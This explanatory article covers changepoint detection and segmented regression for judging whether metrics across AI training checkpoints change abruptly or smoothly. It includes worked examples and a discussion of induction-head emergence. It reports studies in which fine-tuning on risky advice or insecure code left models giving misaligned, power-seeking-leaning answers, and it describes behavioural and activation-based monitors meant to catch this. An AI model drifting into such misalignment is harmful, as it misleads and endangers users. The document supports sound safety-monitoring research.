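# Changepoint detection for judging whether drift in AI training is abrupt or smooth

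## The question and the data

Changepoint detection is a branch of statistics that looks for the points in an ordered series of measurements where the process behind them changed. It began in the 1950s in industrial quality control, where it was used to find when the average of a measured quantity had shifted. Climatologists, geneticists and financial analysts have since taken it up, as have researchers who want to know whether a neural network's behaviour and inner workings change gradually or abruptly during training. The statistical methods help with this, but they address a narrower question than people usually have in mind.

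### A rise between two checkpoints

A neural network trains in steps, and a long run can take more than a hundred thousand of them. At each step, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The training program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Researchers can later take the same measurement on each checkpoint and put the results in training order to get a metric series.

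Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, has 154 public checkpoints from a single training run. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 19 of them in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. They fed 96 long documents through each checkpoint and computed two numbers for every document at every layer: how far the document's internal representation is from those of the other documents, and along how many directions it varies from word to word. When these numbers are plotted against each other, fully trained models from other families cluster in one region. The metric is the share of points from the later half of Pythia's layers that fall in that region. Almost none do at step 256, but the vast majority do at step 512.

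EleutherAI saved no checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, so we don't know how the metric changed between them. It may have jumped at step 300. It may have followed a steep S-curve, such as a logistic curve centred on step 384 that takes 100 steps for the middle 80% of its rise and passes through 0.4% at step 256 and 99.6% at step 512. Or the trend may have bent upward at step 256 and climbed by about 0.4 percentage points per step until it reached its maximum. All of these fit the two measurements, and no statistical method can choose among them from the saved checkpoints alone.

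The data do give an upper bound on how long the rise took. Nearly all of it happened within 256 steps, less than 0.2% of a 143,000-step run. The same interval looks much wider on the logarithmic axis that Song and colleagues use, where it takes up one of about seventeen doublings.

### What researchers measure

Some metric series, such as the rate of harmful answers, track behavioural drift, which is change in a model's outputs during training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model (trained a finished model further) on risky financial advice, then sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. With 400 answers per checkpoint and a true rate of 10%, the measured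 rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and probably more, because answers to the same question resemble each other. Small fluctuations in such a series are therefore weak evidence of real change.

Grammatical accuracy is another behavioural metric. Researchers show the model pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", and count how often it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, used a cruder related metric. They trained a tiny model on Shakespeare one character at a time and counted how many of the words it produced were real.

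Other series track representational drift, which is change over training in a model's weights or activations (the numbers it computes as it reads a text). For example, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, ran 115 neutral prompts through a model every 10 steps of fine-tuning and averaged the activations at one layer. They then measured how far that average had moved from its starting point along seven directions that represent traits such as honesty and power-seeking.

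The direction of a weight update is a different sort of representational metric. Every 5 steps, Rao and colleagues saved the small set of weights they were training. For each saved step, they took the weights from 5 steps earlier and 5 steps later, subtracted the current weights from both, and computed the cosine of the angle between the two differences. The cosine is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they double back. A spike in this series marks a turn, but it doesn't show how far the weights have moved or whether the model's answers have become worse.

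Behavioural and representational series can easily diverge. Nghiem and colleagues report two fine-tuning runs of the same model that moved equally far along the main axis of drift but ended with 4.0% and 29.2% misaligned answers. A jump in a representational series is therefore weak evidence of a jump in behaviour, unless someone has also measured the behaviour.

### Four shapes of change

Suppose each measurement is a true value m(t) at training step t, plus noise. Four shapes for m(t) cover most of what researchers fit:

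- **Steady trend:** m(t) = a + b·t. The metric moves at the same rate throughout.
- **Level shift:** m(t) = a up to step τ, and a + d after it. The mean jumps by d.
- **Slope change:** m(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ). The line bends at τ and its slope changes by c, but it has no gap.
- **S-curve:** m(t) = a + d / (1 + exp(−(t − τ)/w)). The metric rises by d in total, fastest at τ, and w sets how gradual the rise is.

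A changepoint is a position where the parameters of the fitted model change. The level shift and the slope change each have one at τ. The S-curve has none, because a single formula covers the whole run and τ is only its midpoint.

The transition width, the distance over which this S-curve goes from 10% to 90% of its total rise, is about 4.4 times w. As w shrinks towards zero, the S-curve becomes a level shift. In practice the two are indistinguishable long before then, because a rise much narrower than the gap between checkpoints looks like a jump whatever its true form.

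The apparent shape of the drift also depends on the horizontal axis. Many researchers plot against the logarithm of the training step, and a straight line on that axis becomes a curve that flattens out on a linear one. Anyone describing the shape should therefore specify the axis.

### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Papers on training often call a rapid change a phase transition. In physics, the term refers more strictly to a qualitative change in a system's state at a critical value of some condition. The condition that the experimenter varies, such as temperature, is the control parameter. The order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes one phase from the other, as density distinguishes water from steam.

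In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, as density does when water boils. In a continuous (or second-order) transition it grows from zero without a jump, as magnetisation does when iron cools through its critical temperature.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard mathematics, which goes back to the physicist Lev Landau. Let m now stand for the order parameter, and let S(m) be a function that the system tends to minimise. A simple case is S(m) = (r/2)·m² + (u/4)·m⁴, with u positive and r depending on the control parameter. While r is positive, the minimum is at m = 0. When r is negative, the minima are at m = ±√(−r/u). The transition is continuous because the size of m at these minima grows from zero as r falls below zero.

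A first-order transition requires a cost function with two separate valleys. The system switches when the second valley becomes the deeper one. The odds of finding the system in valley 2 rather than valley 1 are roughly exp(Λ·(S₁ − S₂)), where S₁ and S₂ are the function's values at the bottom of each valley and Λ grows with the size of the system. If S₁ − S₂ rises at a steady rate k as the control parameter g passes its critical value g*, the probability of valley 2 is 1 / (1 + exp(−Λk(g − g*))). This is the S-curve from the list above with width w = 1/(Λk), so doubling Λ halves the width.

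Even a first-order phase transition is smooth in a finite system and becomes a true jump only in the limit of infinite size. The mark of a phase transition is that the change sharpens as the system grows. Physicists use the term "crossover" for a rapid change that never becomes a true break, however large the system.

Lavie and colleagues found both discontinuous and continuous transitions in a small network that learns to copy the previous item in a sequence. Their control parameter is the number of training examples. With softmax attention, the standard mechanism in language models for deciding which earlier words to draw on, the error drops discontinuously at around 300 examples. With a simplified linear version, the network first goes through a continuous transition, then shifts towards copying through a crossover. They note that this crossover, too, can look sharp in a finite experiment.

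Training time is an awkward control parameter because it can't be held fixed while the network settles, the way a physicist can hold water at 99 °C. Waiting longer means more training. Hong and Hong, who describe how training time came to stand in for temperature, repeat a caution from a review by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues that deep learning runs far from equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor in that field. The step count also depends on arbitrary choices. For example, a lower learning rate, which makes the adjustment at each step smaller, usually spreads the same change over more steps. And because the step count only increases, researchers can't reverse it to see whether the change undoes itself at the same point, as a physicist can by cooling steam to see whether it condenses at the temperature where the water boiled.

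### Three claims that need different evidence

Researchers in this field often conflate three claims: that an algorithm detected a changepoint, that the change was fast, and that the network went through a phase transition.

Detection is the weakest of them. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018) describes it as a model selection problem. The algorithm (PELT is a common choice) cuts the series into segments and adds up how badly a simple model fits each one. When the number of changes is unknown, it also adds a penalty for complexity. It keeps the segmentation with the lowest total. Evidence for a change is therefore an improvement in fit that outweighs the penalty, under a realistic model of the noise.

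The mathematics also assumes that the series consists of stable stretches with abrupt changes between them, so detecting a changepoint can't by itself show that a change was abrupt. For example, the series 0, 1, 2, up to 9 is a steady trend. Fitting one mean to it gives a total squared error of 82.5, while fitting separate means to the first five and last five values reduces the total to 20. A level-shift model with a modest penalty will therefore report a changepoint in the middle of the series, even though the values rise at a constant rate.

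To say how fast a change happened, researchers need to estimate the width of the transition and compare it with the length of the run, the width of other changes in the same run, or some other reference. The estimate requires checkpoints during the transition. Where there are none, as with Pythia between steps 256 and 512, researchers can give only an upper limit on the width. They also need a metric that doesn't create a jump by applying a threshold to a quantity that changes smoothly.

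A claim about a phase transition needs much more: an order parameter that separates the two phases, a control parameter with a critical value, and evidence from systems of several sizes that the change sharpens as they grow. Song and colleagues interpret the Pythia result as a phase transition, with training step as the control parameter. A second quantity, which describes how far the movement at one layer carries over to the next, supports this interpretation by dropping abruptly in the same interval, but a third changes sign without a jump. The main metric also fails to separate the phases at the start of training, when 89% of the untrained network's points already lie in the region meant to mark trained models. Song and colleagues explain that the untrained network is only passing through this region, and they use the second quantity to tell the cases apart. That seems reasonable, but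 it means the main metric can't serve as an order parameter alone. They followed only one model through training, so it is unknown whether the change sharpens with size.

Some papers make much stronger claims. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) calls phase transitions in alignment fine-tuning "an established empirical phenomenon". The main evidence it cites is that models learn the directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. This suggests that the learning is fast, but doesn't by itself establish a phase transition. Even the evidence for speed may be weaker than it sounds. Rao and colleagues alternated risky and safe training data and saw one spike in the direction of the weight updates, near step 200, but no similar spike later in the sequence.

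### Why the shape matters for monitoring

Testing a model's behaviour takes time and money, so developers test at intervals. Suppose they test every 50 training steps. If the rate of harmful answers takes 200 steps to climb from safe to dangerous, about four tests will fall during the climb, and the developers can stop training before it ends. If the climb takes 10 steps, the chance that a test falls during it is only one in five. If none does, the next test will still find the damage, provided it lasts, but the developers will have had no warning.

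Lavie and colleagues raise the same worry about capabilities. A model that gains one without any prior signal could move into a higher risk class before anyone has prepared for it. In theory, the type of transition affects whether there is a signal. The order parameter fluctuates more and more before a continuous transition, and these fluctuations could serve as a warning, but there may be no warning before a first-order transition.

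Closely spaced checkpoints help in either case. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code for 40 steps and saved a checkpoint every 5 steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before broader misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, using an earlier checkpoint instead of the final weights would have avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of task performance.

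Measurements can be spaced more closely when each one takes less compute. Nghiem and colleagues propose reading the activations at every checkpoint and running the full behavioural test only when the activations look suspicious. With readings 10 steps apart, their monitor raised the alarm no later than the behavioural test in 20 of 24 dangerous runs. It may need recalibration for a new architecture or training method.

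## PELT and level shifts

*Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2012) introduced the PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) algorithm for long records, such as genomes and financial data, on which earlier exact methods were slow. Its most familiar form detects level shifts and assumes that the series is flat between them. This assumption matters a great deal for checkpoint series because they often slope. They are also short, so PELT's speed is of little benefit.

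### The penalised cost

Let y₁, …, yₙ be the metric at n checkpoints, and suppose m changepoints divide the series into m + 1 segments. PELT finds the number and positions of changepoints that minimise

C(segment 1) + C(segment 2) + … + C(segment m + 1) + β·m

C is the segment cost, which is low when the model fits the segment well, and β is the penalty for each changepoint. Without a penalty, the best solution would give every checkpoint its own segment, because an extra break never makes the fit worse.

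For level shifts, the usual segment cost is the squared error, Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², where ȳ is the mean of the segment. The same cost follows from assuming that the values in a segment are independent draws from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known variance σ². Under this assumption, minus twice the log-likelihood, a standard measure of how badly the model fits, is the squared error divided by σ², plus a term that is the same for every segmentation. A penalty of β on the likelihood scale therefore corresponds to a penalty of σ²β on the squared-error scale.

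The penalty therefore has to match the metric's units and noise. Converting a misalignment rate from a fraction to a percentage multiplies every squared error by 10,000, so the penalty has to grow by the same factor.

A second Gaussian cost lets the variance change along with the mean. For a segment of L values, the cost is L·(log v + 1), where v is the average squared deviation from the segment's mean. Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead (2014) used it in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* on data whose noise level they didn't know in advance. It can also detect when a metric becomes noisier while its mean stays the same. It fails when all the values in a segment are identical, because v is then zero and log v is minus infinity. This would happen if a rate of harmful answers stayed at exactly 0% for several checkpoints.

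### Finding the best segmentation

A series of 20 checkpoints has 524,288 possible segmentations, and a series of 200 has about 8 × 10⁵⁹. PELT builds on an older method, optimal partitioning, to avoid checking them one by one.

Let F(t) be the lowest penalised cost for the first t values. The best segmentation of those values has a last changepoint at some position s, and everything before s must itself have the best possible segmentation. This gives the recursion

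F(t) = the minimum over all s < t of [F(s) + C(yₛ₊₁, …, yₜ) + β]

with F(0) = −β, which cancels the penalty for the first segment. The algorithm computes F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(n), and records the best s each time. Tracing these records back from n gives the changepoints.

PELT adds a pruning rule that shortens the list of candidates. Suppose the algorithm has reached checkpoint s and finds that, for some earlier candidate t,

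F(t) + C(yₜ₊₁, …, yₛ) ≥ F(s)

PELT can then drop t for good. For any later checkpoint T, a single segment from t + 1 to T costs at least as much as its two parts, t + 1 to s and s + 1 to T, because splitting a segment never increases its squared error. Putting the last changepoint at t therefore costs at least F(t) + C(yₜ₊₁, …, yₛ) + C(yₛ₊₁, …, y_T) + β. By the inequality above, that is no less than F(s) + C(yₛ₊₁, …, y_T) + β, which is the cost of putting it at s. A dropped candidate could at best have tied, so pruning doesn't change the minimum cost. For costs that can rise after a split, Killick and colleagues add a constant to the rule to compensate.

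They also prove that, under certain conditions, the expected running time grows in proportion to n. The most important condition is that the number of changepoints grows in proportion to the length of the series, which keeps segments short and lets the algorithm discard candidates steadily. The changes must also be large enough, relative to the penalty, to justify adding a changepoint. If the rule never removes a candidate, the running time grows with n².

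Training runs generally don't meet the main condition, because saving checkpoints twice as often doubles n without adding any changes to the run. Killick and colleagues note that their assumption may fail when a fixed period is sampled more densely. This hardly matters for checkpoint series, because even without pruning, the recursion compares 210 candidates for 20 checkpoints and 20,100 for 200, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (Maidstone, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) presents an algorithm that stays fast on long series with few changes, but a series of 200 values doesn't need it.

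PELT's exactness is useful for series of any length. Binary segmentation, a popular alternative, finds the best single break, then looks for the best break on each side of it, and never revisits an earlier choice. Killick and colleagues used both methods to find switches between calm and stormy periods in more than seven years of hourly wave heights from the North Atlantic. PELT found 17 changes, while binary segmentation found only 6, none of them between 2008 and 2012.

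### How a ramp becomes a staircase

A level-shift model can report changepoints on a steady trend, as in the 0-to-9 example above. How many it reports depends on the penalty. Take the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, which a straight line fits perfectly. The squared error of L consecutive whole numbers around their mean is (L³ − L)/12, which gives 0.5 for two numbers, 2 for three, 5 for four and 42 for all eight. The best segmentations are:

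| Breaks | Segments | Squared error | Total at a penalty of 5 | Optimal when the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–8 | 42 | 42 | above 32 |
| 1 | 1–4, 5–8 | 10 | 15 | 5.5 to 32 |
| 2 | 1–3, 4–6, 7–8 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 2 | 17 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

At a penalty of 5, PELT returns two breaks. The recursion gives F(1) to F(8) as 0, 0.5, 2, 5, 7.5, 9, 12 and 14.5. In the last step, the totals for candidates s = 0 to s = 7 are 42, 33, 23, 17, 15, 14.5, 14.5 and 17. Pruning starts at checkpoint 6, where PELT drops s = 0 and s = 1, so it compares 32 candidates instead of 36. Binary segmentation would stop after the first break, because splitting either half again would reduce the error by 4, less than the penalty of 5.

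The positions of the breaks are partly arbitrary. Segments of three, three and two values give the same total in any order, so breaks after checkpoints 3 and 6, 3 and 5, or 2 and 5 are equally good, and the software returns one of these pairs. The number of breaks also depends on where the series ends. At the same penalty, PELT returns no breaks for the first four values, one for the first six and two for all eight, although the slope never changes.

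A level-shift detector fits a ramp as a series of flat steps. This is the correct output for PELT, because no other set of flat segments has a lower penalised cost.

### Choosing the penalty

Most penalties come from information criteria, which weigh fit against the number of parameters. If each changepoint adds one parameter, a new mean, the penalty on the squared-error scale is 2σ² under AIC (the Akaike information criterion) and σ²·log n under BIC (the Bayesian information criterion). Counting the changepoint's position as a second parameter doubles both penalties.

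Either way, someone has to estimate σ², and on a series with a trend, the estimate depends on whether the trend counts as noise. The ordinary variance of the values 1 to 8 is 6, which gives a BIC penalty of about 12.5, and PELT finds one break. Another common estimate, half the average squared difference between neighbours, is 0.5. The penalty is then about 1, and PELT finds three breaks.

With more checkpoints, a level-shift model is more likely to fit breaks to a smooth rise. Suppose a metric rises steadily by R in total over n checkpoints, with independent noise of variance σ². A single break in the middle reduces the squared error by about R²n/16, while the BIC penalty is only σ²·log n. With 100 checkpoints, the reduction exceeds the penalty once R is above about 0.86σ. For a misalignment rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, that is a rise of 1.3 points over the whole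 run. If R is 10σ, the step function with the lowest penalized error has about seven levels.

Haynes and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. They generated series with genuine changepoints but let the mean wander slowly within each segment, then fitted a model that assumed the mean was constant within each segment. The AIC, BIC and Hannan–Quinn penalties were all far too low to recover the right number of changepoints and produced many false ones. The problem also appeared in real measurements from a probe lowered down a borehole, where the signal drifts between abrupt changes in rock type. BIC divided that series into 218 segments, while the segmentation that looked most sensible to the researchers had 12.

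They recommend running PELT over a range of penalties instead of relying on a single value. Their algorithm, CROPS (Changepoints for a Range of PenaltieS), makes this efficient. As the penalty rises, the number of changepoints can only stay the same or fall, so the answer changes at a limited number of penalty values. If two penalties give m₀ and m₁ changepoints, with m₀ larger, CROPS next tries

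β = (Q(m₁) − Q(m₀)) / (m₀ − m₁)

where Q(m) is the lowest cost with m changepoints before any penalty. On the ramp, the switch from two breaks to one comes at (10 − 4.5)/(2 − 1) = 5.5.

Researchers can then plot Q(m) against m and look for an "elbow", the point where further breaks stop reducing the cost by much. Haynes and colleagues chose 12 segments this way. The method is sensible for separating large changes from small ones, but it doesn't correct for a model with the wrong shape. On the ramp, the cost falls from 42 to 10 with the first break, then only to 4.5 with the second and 2 with the third. The elbow is clearly at one break, and that break remains at every penalty from 5.5 to 32. A changepoint that persists across a wide range of penalties may still be part of a smooth trend.

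### Minimum segment length

Most software also lets the user set a minimum segment length, mainly to stop a single odd checkpoint from becoming its own segment. In an otherwise flat series of 100 values with a BIC penalty, one value about three standard deviations from the rest is enough to justify two changepoints, one on each side of it. If every segment must contain at least three values, the odd value is grouped with at least two ordinary neighbours, and the threshold rises to more than five standard deviations.

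A minimum segment length prevents PELT from isolating a genuine phase shorter than the minimum, or placing a change very close to either end of the run. It can also change the result for reasons unrelated to noise. With a minimum of three, the eight-point ramp can be split into at most two segments, so PELT finds one break instead of two at a penalty of 5.

The minimum segment length is measured in checkpoints rather than training steps, because PELT uses the order of the values and ignores the gaps between them. If a team saves checkpoints every 10 steps early in training and every 1,000 steps later, three checkpoints span 20 steps in one part of the run and 2,000 in the other. The minimum also complicates pruning. The pruning rule assumes that the algorithm can put a changepoint at s, but it can't until enough values have followed s. On a short series, it is easy to avoid this problem by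 running the recursion without pruning.

### An optimum is not a significance test

PELT returns the segmentation with the lowest penalised cost. It doesn't give a p-value or a confidence interval for the position of a changepoint, and the penalty doesn't set a false-alarm rate the way a 5% significance level does.

For 100 checkpoints of pure noise with known variance, a break at one position chosen in advance would reduce the cost by more than the BIC penalty about 3% of the time. PELT's chance of finding at least one false changepoint is much higher, because it searches all 99 positions and can combine several breaks.

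Running an ordinary test afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a researcher takes the single-break solution for the ramp and compares the values 1 to 4 with the values 5 to 8. The means are 2.5 and 6.5, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.005. This p-value is too small, because the algorithm chose the split that separates the two sides most strongly. The test also can't distinguish a jump from a steady climb, because the two halves have different means in both cases.

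The position of a changepoint is also uncertain. According to Truong and colleagues, theoretical guarantees usually concern the position as a fraction of the series' length, and the estimated fraction converges to the true one as the series grows. The error in samples generally doesn't shrink to zero, even in simple models. A reported change "after checkpoint 37" is therefore an estimate, and the true change could easily be a few checkpoints away.

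Researchers can estimate the error rate by simulation. They generate many series from a smooth curve with realistic noise, run PELT on them with the same settings, and count how often it reports a changepoint. The noise has to include any correlation between neighbouring checkpoints, because that correlation also produces false changepoints.

### Removing a trend first

Since trends cause staircases, an obvious remedy is to subtract a straight line from the series before running PELT. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, did this with data from Moltbook, a social platform where language-model agents post and reply to one another. Roughly four times a day during April and May 2026, her software sampled up to 750 posts and converted each into a vector representing its meaning. She derived two series from these vectors. Semantic homogeneity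 is the average similarity between posts in the same sample, and run-to-run drift is how far the average vector moved since the previous sample.

These series run over observation time, not training time. They track what a changing population of agents posted, so a changepoint can occur without any change in a model's weights. For example, a surge of automated promotional posts could cause one.

Kopteva removed a linear trend from each series, then ran PELT with a minimum segment length of three and a cost that responds to any change in the distribution of values, not only in their mean. For a segment of L values, this cost is L − (1/L)·Σ exp(−γ(yₛ − yₜ)²), where the sum covers all pairs of values in the segment and γ sets how close two values must be to count as similar. She tried a range of penalties and kept the one with the best BIC-like score. She then repeated the analysis twice, once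 with that penalty divided by √3 and once with it multiplied by √3.

For homogeneity, PELT found 12 changepoints at the selected penalty, 22 at the lower one and 5 at the higher one. For drift, the counts were 5, 17 and 3, in the same order. Tripling the penalty from the lowest to the highest value therefore reduced the number of changepoints by a factor of four to six. The changepoints that remained at the highest penalty fell around 8 April and 7, 11, 26 and 30 May for homogeneity, and around 10 April and 8 and 26 May for drift. Some of these dates nearly coincide, which is mildly encouraging, but both series come from the same sampled posts, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

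Kopteva calls all of these boundaries "candidate" segmentation points. She would interpret one as a transition in the population only if the behaviour before and after it differed persistently over several observations and a separate measure, such as the mix of words in the posts, also changed. She would treat a brief change that reversed itself as only a disturbance. This caution seems right, given how much the number of boundaries depends on the penalty.

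Detrending brings a risk of its own, because a straight line fitted to a series with a true step absorbs part of the step. Take the series 0, 0, 0, 0, 21, 21, 21, 21. It has one level shift, and PELT with the squared-error cost finds exactly that shift at any penalty below 882. The best-fitting line through the eight values has a slope of 4. Subtracting it leaves

3.5, −0.5, −4.5, −8.5, 8.5, 4.5, 0.5, −3.5

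The two flat stretches have become two falling ramps, and the difference between the averages of the two halves has shrunk from 21 to 5. For any penalty between 8 and about 59, PELT now splits each ramp in two, giving three changepoints, after the second, fourth and sixth checkpoints. Above about 59 it finds none, and below 8 it makes every checkpoint its own segment, so no penalty gives the single true break alone.

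Kopteva found a related artefact in her own data. After she removed a linear trend, homogeneity values about five or six days apart were negatively correlated, which suggested a slow oscillation. When she subtracted each month's average instead, the correlation shrank from −0.160 to −0.003. She concluded that the apparent oscillation depended on how she had removed the trend. The candidate changepoints also come from linearly detrended series, so some of them may depend on the detrending method too.

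Estimating the trend and the breaks together is safer. Truong and colleagues describe a segment cost that fits a separate line to each segment and adds up the squared errors. With this cost, the ramp from 1 to 8 has zero error with no breaks, and the step from 0 to 21 has zero error with one. Each segment needs at least three checkpoints, because a line fits any two points perfectly. The BIC penalty also doubles, because each changepoint adds a slope as well as a level.

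The fitted lines can still be disconnected at each break, so this model allows a jump even where only the metric's slope changed. Continuous piecewise lines, which meet at the breaks, are better suited to slope changes. Either model would approximate a smooth S-curve with several straight pieces, much as the level-shift model approximates a ramp with several flat ones. To check whether a smooth curve describes the data better, the researcher can fit one too and compare the models, for example by BIC.

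## Segmented regression and the emergence of induction heads

Segmented regression fits straight lines that meet at breakpoints, and estimates both the slopes and the breakpoint positions. Researchers have used it to find when induction heads emerge in language models, a rapid change that many papers describe as a phase transition.

### What an induction head does

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) it uses to predict the next one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Petra Kovac" appears early in a text and "Petra" appears again later, the head attends to "Kovac" and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

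Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, investigated what determines when these heads form. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 million, 125 million and 350 million weights, each on 1 billion tokens of web text. They saved 30 checkpoints per run, close together at first and 100 million tokens apart by the end. They also measured six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

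Their main metric is the prefix-matching score. They give the model a random string of up to 50 tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they record how strongly a head attends to the token that came after it in the first copy, then average the results. A perfect induction head would score 1. The metric series follows the best-scoring head in the model.

Aoyama and colleagues varied three conditions. Batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each weight update, ranged from 4 to 512. Context size, the length of a sequence in tokens, ranged from 4 to 2,048. The third condition was the share of sequences in which some pair of neighbouring tokens occurs more than once.

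### Fitting joined lines

With J breakpoints, the model for the metric y at training step t is

y = b₀ + b₁·t + Σⱼ gⱼ·(t − τⱼ)₊

where (x)₊ is short for max(0, x). This is the slope-change formula with room for several bends. Each term in the sum is called a hinge and adds gⱼ to the slope after τⱼ.

Suppose a score stays at 0 until step 1,000, climbs steadily to 0.8 at step 1,400 and remains there. The formula describes it exactly with b₀ = b₁ = 0, τ₁ = 1,000, g₁ = 0.002, τ₂ = 1,400 and g₂ = −0.002.

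If the breakpoints were known, ordinary least squares would give the other parameters directly. The simplest way to estimate the breakpoints is therefore to try many combinations, fit the lines for each and keep the combination with the smallest squared error. This is easy with one or two breakpoints, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more are added.

A faster method comes from the statistician Vito Muggeo, who introduced his software to users of the R programming language in *segmented* (Muggeo, 2008). The method starts from a guess for the breakpoint and allows a gap between the fitted lines there. In the example, if the guess for the first bend is step 1,050, the rising line is at 0.1 there and the flat line is at 0. Since the slopes differ by 0.002 per step, the lines cross 50 steps earlier, at step 1,000. The algorithm moves the breakpoint there, refits the lines and repeats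 until the gap closes.

On noisy data, the algorithm can settle on a breakpoint that fits better than those nearby but isn't the best overall. To reduce this risk, *Early African Swine Fever Dynamics in Wild Boar After Reemergence in Catalonia* started the algorithm from seven guesses and kept the best fit.

Aoyama and colleagues fitted three joined lines to every score curve because the curves appeared to have a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. They defined the first breakpoint as the emergence point and used the slope of the second line to describe how steeply the score rose.

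### When the heads emerge

Larger batches made induction heads emerge after fewer updates but more tokens. At a context size of 1,024, the average emergence point over three random seeds was about 3,200 updates with a batch size of 16 and about 810 with a batch size of 512. The paper's table appears to give these averages as base-10 logarithms. Each update with the larger batch uses 32 times as many tokens, so the two points fall at about 53 million and 430 million tokens.

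Longer contexts also reduced the number of updates before emergence and made the rise steeper. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. More repetition also made the rise steeper, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but had no statistically significant effect on timing. This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't affect timing, because the correlation was −0.64 across only a handful of runs.

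Aoyama and colleagues summarise the timing in one equation, fitted to 35 models. If B is the batch size and C the context size, the number of updates before emergence is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Both exponents would be 1 if only the number of tokens mattered and 0 if only the number of updates mattered, and the estimates fall in between.

They report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed emergence points. This somewhat overstates the equation's accuracy, because they measured both in tokens. To convert from updates, they multiplied both by the same B·C, which varies enormously between runs and so raises the correlation. Their cross-validation is a better guide. They fitted the equation to 28 models and predicted the other seven, and it still did well, explaining between 77% and 93% of the variance in the held-out models.

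They also conclude that model size doesn't affect timing. Their estimate of its effect is close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval is wide enough that the largest model could need anywhere from about half to nearly twice as many updates as the smallest.

For the Pythia models, the equation gives an emergence point of about 400 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. An earlier paper, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025), defines the transition as the first checkpoint at which a metric exceeds a threshold, and places it at 2 billion tokens in Pythia. This definition gives a later date because a fitted breakpoint marks the start of the rise, whereas the metric crosses the threshold later, and the date is then rounded up to the next saved checkpoint.

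Step 400 falls between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, the same interval in which Song and colleagues found their change in Pythia-1.4B. The two changes may be related, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that.

### Testing whether there is a breakpoint

To test for a bend at a position chosen in advance, a researcher can use an ordinary F-test, called a Chow test in this setting. The test compares the fit with and without the bend.

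This test fails when the software estimates the breakpoint's position. Under the null hypothesis that the slope never changes, g is zero and τ can take any value without affecting the line, so the standard theory behind the p-value doesn't apply. The p-value comes out too small, as in the t-test on PELT's break, because the software has already searched for the best position.

A supremum test accounts for the search. As *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) describes it, the researcher computes the F-statistic at every permitted position and uses the largest. Positions near the ends of the series are excluded, because a line fitted to two or three points can produce a large statistic by chance. The largest statistic needs its own critical values, and these can depend on how the explanatory variables behave over time. *Inference under random limit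 bootstrap measures* (2019) therefore recommends simulation methods such as the bootstrap, which works like this:

1. Fit a single straight line to the series and save the residuals, the differences between the data and the line.
2. Create a new series by adding reshuffled residuals to the line.
3. Search the new series for its best breakpoint and record the largest F-statistic.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated series with a statistic at least as large as the real one.

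The residuals should come from the model without breaks, as *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) stresses, because the simulation has to show what the search finds when there is no break. Plain reshuffling destroys any correlation between neighbouring checkpoints, so a series with correlated noise needs a form of reshuffling that preserves it.

The Davies test avoids simulation by putting an upper bound on the p-value. Let M be the largest of the test statistics, each of which would follow a standard normal distribution if there were no bend. Let V be the total amount by which the statistic moves up and down as the candidate breakpoint moves along the run. For a slope change in one direction,

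p ≤ Φ(−M) + V·exp(−M²/2)/√(8π)

where Φ(−M) is the p-value for a single position chosen in advance. With M = 2.5 and V = 2, that p-value is 0.006, but the bound is 0.024. The second term is the price of the search.

Even a correct test can make weak evidence look strong. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, a study of people rather than neural networks, reports a bootstrap p-value of 0.010 for a bend in the relationship between the two. The test used 99 simulated samples, so 0.01 is about the smallest p-value possible. The model with the bend had a better BIC than a straight line by about 2 points, which is a small margin.

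The null hypothesis in all these tests is a straight line. A smooth curve can also lead to rejection, so rejecting the null doesn't show that the change was abrupt.

### Putting an interval on the breakpoint

Muggeo's algorithm also gives an approximate standard error for the breakpoint, which is the standard error of the gap between the lines divided by the change in slope. In the example, if the gap has a standard error of 0.02, the breakpoint has a standard error of 0.02/0.002 = 10 steps, and a 95% interval extends about 20 steps on each side. If the slope changed by only a tenth as much, the interval would extend about 200 steps on each side.

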